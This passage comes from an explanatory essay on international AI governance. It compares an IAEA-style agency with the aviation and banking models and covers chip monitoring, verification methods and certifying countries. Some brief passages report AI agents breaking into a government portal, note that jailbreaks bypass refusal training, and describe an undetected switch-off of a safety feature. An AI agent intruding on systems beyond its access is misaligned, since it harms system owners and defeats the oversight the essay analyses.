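Both descriptions could be right, because a leak that is small compared with the market may be large for one developer. If companies sold a million advanced chips a year and smugglers diverted 1%, that would be 10,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the model in the example needs after two years. Small measurement errors at Japan's Rokkasho plant matter for the same reason. A Chinese developer might not even need smugglers, because controls on shipping hardware do not prevent it from renting chips in a foreign data centre.

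### What inspectors could check

To check a limit on training, an agency would have to find the data centres, work out what the chips were doing and notice if someone had tampered with the evidence. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. The most important are:

| Method | What it could do | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Show what hardware is there | Usable now |
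| Electricity and heat readings | Find large data centres | Usable now |
| Cloud providers' records | Show who is using many chips, and for what kind of work | Usable now if providers cooperate |
| Chip registry | Show who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Response-time checks | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Count the operations a chip has done | Needs research |
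| Training records that inspectors can replay | Confirm that a training run happened as declared | Needs research |
| Off-switches in chips | Stop chips that lack a valid licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Block a large training run unless all agree | Speculative |

The methods now available to inspectors work best when sites are large and owners are honest. If each chip in the earlier example used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the original 32,000 would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 3,600 chips needed two years later would draw about 5 megawatts, and their site could pass for an ordinary business data centre. Electricity readings also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses more detailed signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it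 against people who disguise their work.

Response-time checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a coded question to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is 1,000 km farther away than its owner claims, the round trip takes at least 7 milliseconds longer. A dishonest owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The checks could detect smuggled chips but would not show what a chip was computing.

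Inspectors could check the computation by replaying parts of it. The developer would save a copy of the weights at regular intervals and record the data used in between. Inspectors would then pick a few intervals, repeat the training from the first saved copy in each, and see whether it produced the next one. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so that the weights did not have to leave a secure site. Researchers have not yet found a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure.

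Inspectors could use meters on chips to measure how much training had taken place. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that might do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a dishonest owner could interfere with them. Chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop something better, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and the new chips would take about four more years to spread. Even if chipmakers had started in 2026, the meters would not be common until some time between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips without meters.

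The hardware has to reveal tampering but does not have to make it impossible. Ansari recommends this standard, which is the one an IAEA seal has to meet. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive. The greater danger is that a state secretly adds a weakness at the factory, which would compromise every chip made there.

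Another AI Frontiers essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggests that the United States and China could skip the futuristic hardware and give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would be much quicker to set up, but it would require companies to show their secrets to people they have little reason to trust.

Even inspectors with very good access might miss the most important change. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, calls this the "last mile" problem. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would have much more trouble noticing that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down automated research. Turning nuclear material into bomb parts takes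 days or months, but Brundage thinks the dangerous step in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though it might also take months.

### Private companies and their secrets

Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear technology. Kissinger and Allison thought that company scientists were far ahead of any government effort, and Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. But private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics often suggest, because a home state that wants inspections can probably make its companies accept them. IAEA safeguards cover private nuclear plants too, and the US government made the company Hercules accept Soviet inspectors at its gate. In June 2026, the US government also got Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening.

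The IAEA inspects very little in the five nuclear-weapon states. An AI treaty copied faithfully from the NPT would likewise send inspectors to Kenya and Denmark but largely exempt the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are. A better precedent for these two countries is the INF Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other.

AI companies have good reason to worry about inspectors, because a model, unlike a nuclear bomb, might be copied and carried out by an inspector. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. He would let inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to make sure that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. This would protect the model's weights, but inspectors would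 learn little about what the model could do, so someone would still have to test it.

AI also has many more uses than nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same model might help a scientist find a new medicine and a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less clear than they suggest when they contrast it with AI. They describe separating plutonium as having no peaceful purpose, but Japan built its Rokkasho plant to separate plutonium for civilian fuel.

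Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can give up uranium enrichment and still run nuclear power stations on imported fuel, but it cannot easily buy a model that is good at biology and useless for biological weapons. Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, though jailbreaks can bypass this training and fine-tuning can undo it. A government that restricts the whole model also takes it away from scientists and hospitals, so more people have a reason to oppose the restriction than to oppose a ban on enrichment.

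### Is access a good enough reward?

Many countries joined the IAEA for help with radiotherapy, power stations and other peaceful uses. "They're in it for the carrots," Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risks at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop in 2023. He doubted that AI needed the same bargain, because the market might spread the benefits by itself.

The American order of June 2026 weakened this objection, because countries that already had the models learned they could lose them. Stable access to models is the reward in Altman's forum, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). Belfield would instead offer chips, which become outdated within a few years, so a country would have to stay in good standing to keep buying new ones. Nuclear help was less effective at holding countries to their promises, because they could keep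 old reactors running for decades.

But rewards like these mostly appeal to countries that lack the technology. The United States already has the models and the chips, so it would need another reason to accept inspections, such as the right to inspect China. China has its own models and is trying to replace American chips. Other countries can use open-weight models if the conditions become too demanding. Belfield also expects resentment from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and complaints that the agreement divides the world as unfairly as the NPT.

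### Punishing a country that cheats

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW, dealt with violations. It concludes that such agencies are valuable because they establish the facts, but that they depend on powerful states to enforce the rules. The OPCW can send inspectors to a suspected country at very short notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights over the country's chemical weapons, but Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, protected Syria from harsher measures there. Brundage draws a similar lesson from Iran, which was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings.

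An AI agency that reported violations to the Security Council would be weakest against the two countries with the most frontier AI, because the United States and China both have vetoes. Cutting off chip exports might punish a country without the Council's approval. Under Belfield's agreement, the exporting countries would stop selling to a country that broke the rules, and its developers would gradually fall behind. Iran was able to enrich its own uranium after others refused to help, but very few countries could make their own advanced chips.

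Remote off-switches would work faster, but Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving a foreign government that much power over their infrastructure. The IAEA has no such switch for reactors. Several governments could share control of the switch, though nobody has worked out the details.

Neither punishment would have much effect on the most important countries. The United States and its allies make the chips, so they would have to punish themselves. China is already subject to export controls, so there is less left to withhold. The threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would apply to both the United States and China, but Iran is a discouraging precedent because attacks on its nuclear plants ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium.

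### What the defenders and critics would build

| | Is the IAEA a good model? | Preferred approach |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Yes, if access to chips depends on compliance | An agency that inspects companies and data centres, probably without China |
| Brundage | Yes, but an agency is not enough | Minimum safety standards and audits for everyone with very large amounts of computing power |
| Wasil | Partly, because it can verify agreements | Agreements that allow time for safety research, perhaps at a joint laboratory |
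| AI Frontiers critique | No | Standards bodies, existing regulators and treaties on how states use AI |
| Afina and Lewis | No | A scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and product approval like that for medicines |

These people disagree partly because they are trying to control different things. Belfield focuses on the five to ten companies that can afford the largest training runs, and he admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if frontier models stopped needing so many chips. The AI Frontiers critique is about AI in general, including open models that are good enough for most businesses and criminals. An agency could fail to control those models and still be useful for watching the largest developers. Afina and Lewis go too far when they rule out IAEA-style verification, because data centres, unlike models, are physical objects. The UN's panel on AI has since given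 them something like the scientific body they wanted, but it cannot inspect anyone.

Wasil also sets a more modest standard for success. The NPT has to work indefinitely, because nuclear weapons will always be dangerous. An AI agreement might only have to last until researchers know how to control the most advanced systems. Wasil writes that nobody knows how long that will take, and that the time available, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, will depend largely on geopolitics. If ten years were enough, it would matter less that chip controls will eventually stop working, but the most useful verification methods may take most of that time to become available.

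Klyman and Piliero would rather copy agreements that limit what states do with a technology. In the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two navies promised to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly give notice of AI incidents or large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have had to answer to Australia for the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and might have taken more interest in what the company's agents were doing.

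A rule like this would put pressure on home states without sending international inspectors into companies. The closest alternative to Belfield's proposed agency also relies on home states. It borrows from aviation and finance: an international body would certify countries, and each country would inspect its own companies.

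## Aviation and finance: common standards, national enforcement

The regulator in an airliner manufacturer's home state certifies the design, and each country licenses its own airlines. An international organisation writes the minimum standards and checks whether governments enforce them, but it does not approve aircraft and has no power over airlines. Bank supervision works in a similar way. Governments built both systems for private companies that operate in many countries, so these systems are a closer match for frontier AI than treaties on warheads are.

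### How governments share the supervision of aviation

Governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, through a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. ICAO's standards cover matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. ICAO notes that the treaty also recognises every state's complete sovereignty over its own airspace. According to ICAO's description of itself in Impactpool's *ICAO*, only national rules bind an airline, and ICAO cannot close a route or condemn an airline for poor safety.

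ICAO began auditing governments systematically in January 1999, because many people doubted that all of them were supervising aviation properly (ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*). Its auditors look at a country's laws, staff and resources. They do not inspect airlines or airports (ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*). By January 2025 the programme had reached 187 of the 193 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO (2025).

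Other governments decide the consequences of a bad result. When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether the airline's home regulator can supervise it. The FAA rates that regulator against ICAO's standards, not American ones, as it explained when it put Malaysia in the lower of its two categories in 2019. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*). Well-run Mexican airlines therefore lost business because of their government's weak oversight, which gave them a reason to lobby for improvements. Both countries were back in the top category by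 April 2025, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

The EU goes further and bans airlines outright. After an update in June 2026, its list had 154 airlines, including 126 that were banned because the EU considered the national regulators of 16 countries inadequate (The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*). A country-wide ban applies even to airlines the Commission doesn't know about. In the same update, the Commission took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list, citing 20 years of progress in the country's oversight (European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026)). The ban gave Kyrgyzstan a reason to improve, but the small country also needed inspectors, and several governments sent experts to train them.

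### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty data from a single sensor had caused the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered changes to the pilots' manual. That December, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might crash about 15 more times over the lifetime of the fleet, according to an analysis that a congressional committee later published. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

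On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, though FlightGlobal notes that observers could still attribute this to politics. The EU's aviation agency followed on 12 March. The FAA initially saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), and stood by the plane even after the European ban (Fortune, 2019). Canada's transport minister had also resisted, saying he would not hesitate to fly on a MAX. On 13 March he cited new data and closed Canadian airspace to the plane, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. The FAA grounded it soon after, having found new evidence that the crash resembled an earlier one. Within five days airlines had stopped flying all 387 MAX aircraft, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing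 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since*.

The FAA and others later identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes (FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022)), so the foreign regulators had been right to ground the plane. The FAA had certified the plane and knew far more about it than they did, but it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Its demand for firm evidence was reasonable in principle, but a regulator in Beijing or Cologne had less to lose from grounding an American plane needlessly and could treat two similar crashes in five months as sufficient reason.

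For more than four months after the first crash, foreign regulators relied on the FAA's judgement that the plane could keep flying, and the second crash happened during that time. That reliance was a bigger failure than the three days in March. After the second crash, they relied on the FAA less. The EU's agency did its own review and cleared the MAX two months after the FAA did, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

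Accepting a home regulator's approval therefore makes sense only if other regulators keep the power and expertise to reject it. Few host states can examine an AI model, though many can block one. They may also get less warning of problems than aviation regulators do, because a plane crash is obvious, while an AI agent's intrusion into a server may go unnoticed.

### Banks and the Basel Committee

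Finance has several international bodies instead of one:

| Body | Who set it up | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Central bank governors of the Group of Ten, 1974 | Writes standards for banks' capital and supervision |
| Financial Action Task Force | G7, 1989 | Writes standards against money laundering, evaluates countries and lists the weak ones |
| Financial Stability Board | G20, 2009 | Watches for risks to the whole system and coordinates the bodies that write standards |

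The first of these followed the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, which German officials closed in June 1974 at the end of the German business day. It was still morning in New York, where banks that had already paid Herstatt German marks were waiting for dollars they never received. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* lists this failure among the disturbances that led central bank governors to set up the committee at the end of that year.

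Its conclusions have no legal force and were never meant to have any, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. National authorities turn them into binding rules. The best-known standard, from 1988, required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is money that shareholders can lose before depositors do. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needed:

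0.08 × €100 billion = €8 billion

The committee also had to decide how to treat banks with weak home supervisors. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had split itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and did much of its business from London, so no supervisor oversaw the whole group. Regulators closed it in 1991 after discovering an enormous fraud. The following year, the committee decided that every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of overseeing the whole group. If a bank had no such supervisor, a host state could restrict it or keep it out. An AI company that moved to a lenient country would create much the same problem for host states.

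A requirement like 8% is easy to check, but banks can game it. From 2004 the committee's rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, which lowered the capital that some of them needed. The 2008 crisis showed how little capital those banks held, and the committee later limited how far a bank could lower its requirement by using its own models. AI companies that choose their own thresholds and run their own tests have a similar incentive to understate risk.

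The system also depends on the largest financial centres adopting its standards. The EU has postponed the part of the latest Basel rules that covers trading risks, partly because the United States had not adopted them and European banks would have been at a disadvantage.

The Financial Stability Board has even less direct power over banks. Each year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national supervisors make those banks hold extra capital. Mark Carney and Ian Bremmer have suggested an AI forum modelled on the board. Such a forum could name the most dangerous developers but would need national regulators to impose requirements on them.

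### How a grey list hurts a country

The Financial Action Task Force has 40 recommendations, one of which is that banks should know who their customers are. Its evaluators look at whether a country's laws comply and whether police, courts and regulators use them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they fix them. The worst cases, such as North Korea, go on a "black list", and the Task Force can call for countermeasures against them.

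The Financial Action Task Force added Kenya to its grey list in February 2024. No treaty obliged anyone to punish Kenya, and the Task Force does not ask banks to stop dealing with grey-listed countries. But a bank in Frankfurt that handles euro payments for a bank in Nairobi has to worry about its own regulator. It may ask for more documents and raise its fees to cover the cost. If the Kenyan bank brings in little business, the German bank may close its account. An honest Kenyan flower exporter then waits longer for payment because of weaknesses in Kenya's financial supervision.

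*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that gray-listing caused a large fall in the money flowing into a country, averaging 7.6% of GDP according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* found a much smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, the first estimate would mean losing $7.6 billion of inflows over a year, and the second between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion if the effect lasted all year. The estimates differ so much partly because listed countries usually have other problems that also deter investors. The second analysis tried to account for this by comparing flows just before and just after the announcements, and it still found a drop.

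The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger than the evidence that it reduces crime. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how much this reduced it.

Listed countries have long complained that they had no say in the list. In June 2000 the Task Force named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Nauru, Panama and Russia. None of them belonged to the Task Force, whose members had written the criteria. Regional bodies have since given most countries some part in the process, and in 2024 the Task Force changed its criteria to make listing less likely for the poorest countries. The suspicion of a double standard remains. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, and it was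 not listed. One bad rating is not enough for listing, so that may have been correct under the criteria, but it is hard to imagine banks treating the United States the way they treat Kenya.

### Certifying countries instead of AI companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combine these models into a scheme of jurisdictional certification. Two of the 12 co-authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others were academics. They propose an International AI Organization, which would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would cover civilian AI only. The scheme works in five steps:

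1. The organisation writes minimum standards with the help of national regulators, companies and independent experts.
2. Each country adopts the standards in its own law, and its regulator licenses and inspects the companies there.
3. The organisation audits the country. It checks that the law matches the standards and that the regulator can enforce it, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products if any AI in their supply chains comes from an uncertified country.
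5. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

One version of the standards would require three kinds of licence. The first would be for developing and releasing a model that took more than, for example, 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The second would be for the company itself and would depend on its security and its record. The third would be for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed companies and report who was training frontier models.

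These example figures do not fit together perfectly. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 chips reach the model threshold in:

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

In about a month, a data centre just below the limit could therefore train a model that needs a licence, without having to report it. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the model threshold as algorithms improve, and the threshold for data centres would have to change too.

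The organisation could inspect companies for countries that cannot afford a regulator, but only if those countries asked. American inspectors would still examine OpenAI, and Chinese inspectors DeepSeek. This would keep a company's secrets from rival governments, an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA, but outsiders would have to trust the home regulator, as they trusted the FAA. A country could also run its own checks on foreign regulators, as the United States does in aviation.

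Step 4 could be compulsory, so that a country would lose its certificate if it did not enforce the import ban. Governments would normally prefer to leave the burden of punishing a violator to others, but under this rule avoiding that burden would take effort. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a major market left, others might follow.

### A company that moves to an uncertified country

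Suppose that an American company dislikes the conditions of its licence and moves to a small country without a certificate. It earns $40 billion a year, 90% of it in certified countries. If the import bans work, the move costs it:

0.9 × $40 billion = $36 billion a year

It also cannot buy new chips from certified countries or rent their data centres. Its hardware keeps running, but within a few years competitors have much better machines.

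The new host country would suffer too. A local firm that sells translation software abroad could lose its foreign customers because its government had not regulated a frontier laboratory that moved there. Such firms would press the government to seek certification, just as Mexican airlines had reason to press theirs. If the government then adopted the standards and invited the organisation to inspect the laboratory, the company that owns it would have gained nothing by moving.

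The import ban is the weak point, because a customs officer can stop a crate of chips but cannot tell which model helped write the software in a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. They mention certified timber, which auditors track from one certified owner to the next. A similar system might work for a bank that buys access to a model under a contract, but it would work badly for an engineer who pastes code into a chatbot.

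The company could also publish its model weights, and certified countries could then do no more than punish local businesses for using them. Publishing would make little sense for a company that wanted to make $40 billion, but a government that financed a laboratory for political reasons might do it.

Trager and colleagues think the trade bans could be legal under world trade rules, which allow exceptions for safety and national security, as long as the bans are not disguised protectionism. The US government, which objects even to EU fines, would probably dispute that.

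### How much of this AI could copy in 2026

Founding an organisation can be quick. Trager and colleagues, who wanted the new AI regime's structure agreed within six months of a summit, point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago treaty in about a month. Giving an organisation force took much longer in aviation and finance. ICAO's systematic audits began more than 50 years after the treaty. The Basel Committee needed 14 years to produce its first capital standard, and the Task Force published its first list 11 years after its creation by the G7.

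Disasters such as the Herstatt failure and the 2008 crisis in banking sped up some of this. The attacks by OpenAI's agents were a serious warning about AI, but they killed nobody, and governments have not responded as they did to the bank failures.

Aviation safety is also unusually easy to measure. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Much of the improvement came from better engines, radar and training, and Trager and colleagues may give ICAO too much credit for it. Still, governments can count plane crashes, whereas they have no agreed count of dangerous AI failures and no shared thresholds for severe risk.

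An AI organisation could start with things that are easier to check. Auditors could see whether a country makes companies report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, whether its regulator may examine an unreleased model, and whether it has ever done so. Secret rules would be harder to audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often do not publish their rules on these subjects, and a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. Lutnick's order to Anthropic, for example, began as a confidential letter.

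By these tests the EU would probably come closest to earning a certificate. The United States would probably fail, because its federal safeguards for frontier AI are still largely voluntary. Its failure would be a much bigger obstacle than a small country's. Few American travellers notice when the FAA downgrades Bangladesh, but if certified countries banned AI from the United States, their banks and hospitals would lose most of the best models, and their governments would come under great pressure to make an exception.

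American support was essential to the older regimes. Roosevelt invited the other governments to Chicago, and access to the American market gives the FAA's ratings much of their force. The White House opposes a global regulator, but it might object less to certification than to international inspections, because under certification American agencies would do the inspecting. It would first have to make the rules binding at home, which it could do without any international organisation.

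AI does meet some of the conditions. A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, so the export ban is more likely to work than the import ban. The companies also want one set of rules instead of dozens. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. The coalition that Britain wants to form during its G20 presidency could try this. Its members could agree on common audits and accept one another's results, which would save the companies work and give small states better information. Unless the United States joined, though, members would have to exempt American models from the import ban or do without them.
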